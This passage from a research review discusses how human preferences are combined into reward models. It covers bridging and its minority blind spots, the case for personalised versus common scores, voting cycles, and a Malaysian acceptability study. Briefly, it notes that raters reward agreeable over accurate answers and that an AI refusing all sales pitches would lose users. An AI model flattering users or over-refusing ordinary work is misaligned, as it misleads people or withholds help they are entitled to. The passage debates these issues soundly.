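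A lone objection doesn't always reveal a hidden harm, either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a person outvoted two to one may have misread the post. It also presents as a hypothesis the idea that its findings extend to reward models.

Giving a small camp more weight protects whoever is in it. If the four raters had objected to an accurate statement about vaccines, equal weighting would have lowered that statement's score just as much. Larger camps can also agree at someone else's expense. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that people on the political left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. A response that appeals to that prejudice would bridge the political axis and score well. They suggest that bridging may need extra constraints for this reason. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) cautions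 that even without prejudice, rewarding agreement may conflict with a community's need to express dissent or protest.

### Personal scores or a common one

Another answer to the minority objection is to stop giving everyone the same score. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. People lose out on each feature where their taste is in the minority, and these losses add up. If 60% of people hold the majority taste on each of three unrelated features, only about 22% hold it on all three.

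Gârbacea also argues that no method of combining preferences is neutral. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of picks favor A over B, two-thirds favor B over C, and two-thirds favor C over A. To match those picks, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Any common score therefore misrepresents at least one of the three comparisons.

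*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses PRISM to make a more political version of the case. It argues that a single reward model rests on "an illusion of consensus" and distributes its benefits unfairly. Part of its proposed remedy is for companies to give more of the people affected a say in how models should behave.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to choosing a single winner for each prompt in *Hidden Consensus*. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

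The 79% is weaker evidence of shared cultural frames than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. The result also doesn't count against every common score, because a score can rate two acceptable answers equally highly.

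Personalisation works only if people's preferences are stable enough to learn. Gârbacea accepts that some are not, but argues that tastes in communication style are fairly steady and other preferences rightly change with the situation, so better models of individuals are needed. The repeat test suggests that such models would need many judgments from each person. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks, but gains on real preference data have so far been small or absent.

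Supporters of a common standard worry about losing shared expectations. If each user's model behaves differently, auditors can't easily check how the model behaves or hold its developer responsible. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, go further and reject aggregated preferences as the target. They argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty but in the moment reward answers that agree with them. They would train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let tone, language and a wide range of value judgments vary within those limits.

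This problem affects bridged scores as well as pooled ones, because two camps can share a misconception. Kazeev and Phan would therefore check accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests instead of approval. Their proposal is harder to apply to honesty. They accept that an AI that refused to write any sales pitch would lose its users, so they settle for a standard somewhat higher than the surrounding society's, which still requires someone to decide how much higher.

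The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Gârbacea wants factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties to be the same for everyone, and Kazeev and Phan accept that style can vary. On either view, the insulin warning shouldn't depend on how many raters asked for it. They disagree mostly about value-laden questions, where Gârbacea would personalise answers with safeguards, and about whether representing people's preferences should be the main goal.

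Some philosophers want a common standard that people could justify to one another. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes contractualist proposals, under which AI should follow norms that people with different interests would endorse rather than follow their aggregated preferences. Bridging differs from these proposals, despite the resemblance, because raters approve a response and not the rule that combined their ratings. A minority might reject a rule that counts its objections as viewpoint. A developer who wants this kind of justification would have to ask raters about the rule too.
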